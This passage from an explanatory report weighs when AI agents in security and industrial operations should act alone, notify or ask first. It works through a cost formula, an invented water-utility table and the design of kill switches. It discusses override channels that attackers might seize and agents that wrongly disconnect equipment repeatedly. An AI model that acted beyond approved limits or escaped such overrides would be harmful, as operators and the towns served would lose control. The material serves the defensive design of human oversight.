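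Before an agent acts alone, it can spend a trial period only recommending actions. Ghanem proposes starting this way and then automating only low-risk steps, such as extra logging. The Azure agents can progress from advising to acting alone on approved kinds of fault, and the system automatically reduces their autonomy if they start to fail. Malik reports that they now resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person, in minutes instead of hours.

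A trial can take more than a year. By the same calculation as for shutdown functions, a company needs about 300 correct recommendations in a row to support an error rate below 1%, which takes 60 weeks at five a week. The trial also can't show what the actions would have caused if the system had carried them out automatically.

These limits are easiest to set for one narrow task at a time. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI used to run computer services, predicts that AI will gain more authority through many narrow sets of permissions rather than through one agent that may do anything.

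### When asking first does more harm

Human approval has drawbacks too. During the Iberian blackout, operators had to switch equipment by hand and ran out of time. Ghanem's simulation of a small factory, which ran 1,000 attacks against four kinds of defence, suggests how much a slow response can matter.

| Defence | Average time to containment | Attacks that reached the physical process | False alarms a day |
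|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 310 min | 24.7% | 9 |
| Stronger fixed controls | 220 min | 13.1% | 13 |
| Rules that respond to thresholds | 145 min | 7.1% | 22 |
| Learned policy | 90 min | 3.3% | 11 |

The defences differed in more than speed, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from faster containment. But all four had the same safety limits, including a requirement for approval before blocking critical traffic. The learned policy's advantage therefore probably came mostly from milder steps, such as closer monitoring and extra login checks. This suggests a company can respond much faster without letting software take the most dangerous actions without approval. The simulation assumed reliable data and attacks like those in training, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a real plant.

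The cost rule for acting can be extended to the choice between acting at once and asking. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, c the share of mistaken actions that a person would prevent, D the delay in minutes, and h the extra chance per minute that a real attack succeeds. With C_fp as the cost of a mistaken action and C_fn as the cost of a successful attack, asking first is better when

(1 − p) × c × C_fp > p × h × D × C_fn

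Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being a real attack (p = 0.9), a reviewer catches 80% of false alarms (c = 0.8), a real attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding during each minute of delay (h = 0.001), and a successful attack costs $1 million. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50,000, requiring approval prevents an average loss of $4,000, but each minute of waiting costs an average of $900. Approval is therefore worth waiting for only if it takes less than about four minutes. If wrongly isolating a plant controller costs $2 million, the limit is about three hours. For a faster attack, with h at 0.02, the limits fall to about 13 seconds for the laptop and nine minutes for the controller.

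The formula is slightly biased towards asking an analyst, because it leaves out the real attacks that a tired analyst would let through. If the same analyst took 30 minutes to answer, that would be too slow for the laptop but fast enough for the controller, unless the attack was fast.

### Five decisions at a water utility

In this invented example, a small utility pumps water into two tanks. Each tank holds 1,200 cubic metres above its minimum level and supplies a district that uses 300 cubic metres an hour. If the pumps stop, the utility has 1,200 ÷ 300 = 4 hours before the tanks reach that minimum. The other figures in the table are also invented. "Act alone" means the system only has to log the action, and "act and notify" means it must also alert the person on duty at once.

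| Action | Time available | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address that keeps guessing passwords | Seconds to minutes | A contractor can't log in | Block ends after 10 minutes | Act alone |
| Stop a pump when pressure exceeds its limit | Seconds | Low pressure in some streets | Operator restarts the pump in about 10 minutes | Act and notify |
| End a remote session that sends commands to a pump controller outside booked hours | Minutes | Interrupts an urgent repair | Contractor reconnects in 5 minutes | Act and notify, but ask first while the session is loading a program |
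| Cut a pump controller off from the control room | Up to 4 hours | Operators can no longer see or control the pump | Reconnection takes minutes, but a tank may have overflowed meanwhile | Ask first |
| Reset every controller and supervisory computer | Up to 4 hours | No remote control of either tank during the restart | Nobody can cancel it halfway, and recovery takes an hour | Ask first, with two people approving |

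Fixed logic should stop the pump, because the time is short and the limit is easy to state. No learned model should be able to block that shutdown. A learned model could reasonably end the remote session if it has access to the maintenance calendar. The exception for loading a program matters because an interrupted transfer could leave the controller with incomplete instructions.

The four hours apply only if the danger is an empty tank. An attacker might also raise the pressure or add too much chlorine, which could do harm much faster. The utility therefore needs separate fixed limits on pressure and chlorine that the attacker can't change over the network. Without them, it would have to let software cut off the controller sooner, with less evidence.

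Research on this kind of plant has not yet established which actions are safe to automate. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defence for an emulated plant with two water tanks. It could reset one supervisory computer, the process at one tank, or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and renews its credentials, which may temporarily interrupt operation. Against three types of attack, the best version did almost as well as a defence that could see everything the attacker did. But Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, so the result provides little evidence about whether a town could tolerate the resets.

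"Ask first" also needs a plan for nights, when the only qualified engineer may be asleep 45 minutes away. Four hours is enough for that engineer to arrive, but only if the call gets through. The utility could authorise the system in advance to block new commands to the controller after 20 minutes without an answer, while still letting the controller's readings reach the control room. Ghanem normally requires approval for such a restriction but allows companies to authorise it beforehand for a particular emergency. The rule should not apply while operators are bringing the plant back to a safe state, because they would need to send commands themselves.

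### The override switch

In February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, gives the example of a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts power to whole regions. It gives no probability or method, so it is weak evidence that such a failure is likely. Gartner also sells advice to the security managers it is warning. Its proposed remedy deserves more attention, which is a secure "kill-switch", or override mode, that only authorised operators can access. Gartner calls this essential.

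The Amazon outage is good evidence for such a switch. Monitoring detected the failing health checks at 6:52, and engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36. AWS reports that this brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. The switch still worked after a delay of 2 hours and 44 minutes because the machines were undamaged and ready to return.

A switch is much less useful when the first action does the damage. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the trip near Granada, so stopping further trips a minute later would have been too late to prevent the collapse. Even when harm builds up gradually, how much of it the switch can prevent depends on the other limits. An agent that wrongly disconnects something every two seconds will have done so 150 times by the time an operator reacts five minutes later. If a rate limit allows only one disconnection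 every ten minutes, the same operator can stop the agent after the first.

Using a kill switch can also cause a failure. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began when staff used one to turn off a testing tool. The switch had helped in earlier incidents and staff followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. A company therefore has to test its override on every kind of action it may need to stop.

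An attacker would also want to control the switch, since turning off the defence makes the rest of an attack easier. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt an agent, so that staff can still stop it if one fails. A second channel makes a halt more reliable but gives attackers another target. If each channel fails 5% of the time, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each channel, the chance of taking over at least one is about 2%. Kang and colleagues add that halting must reduce the agent's powers without opening new ways to attack, so the switch should leave fixed blocking rules in force.

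Similarly, ONR does not want operators to be able to cancel a correct action by safety equipment. An override for AI in a plant should therefore turn off the learned model without disabling the fixed trips.

Designers must also decide what state the system should enter when someone presses the switch. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, but a walking robot falls over, possibly onto someone. The robot has to keep balancing to stop safely, so it depends on the same software that the operator may want to shut down. A water utility whose AI runs the pumps has a similar problem, because the town still needs water after someone presses the switch.

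The agencies propose returning to conventional automation or manual control, but people may lose the ability to do so. Google's chapter *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes how engineers automate a task and assume they can still do it by hand, until the functions that allowed this no longer exist. Defender's customers also can't turn off attack disruption entirely without opening a support case, which is a poor arrangement during an outage.
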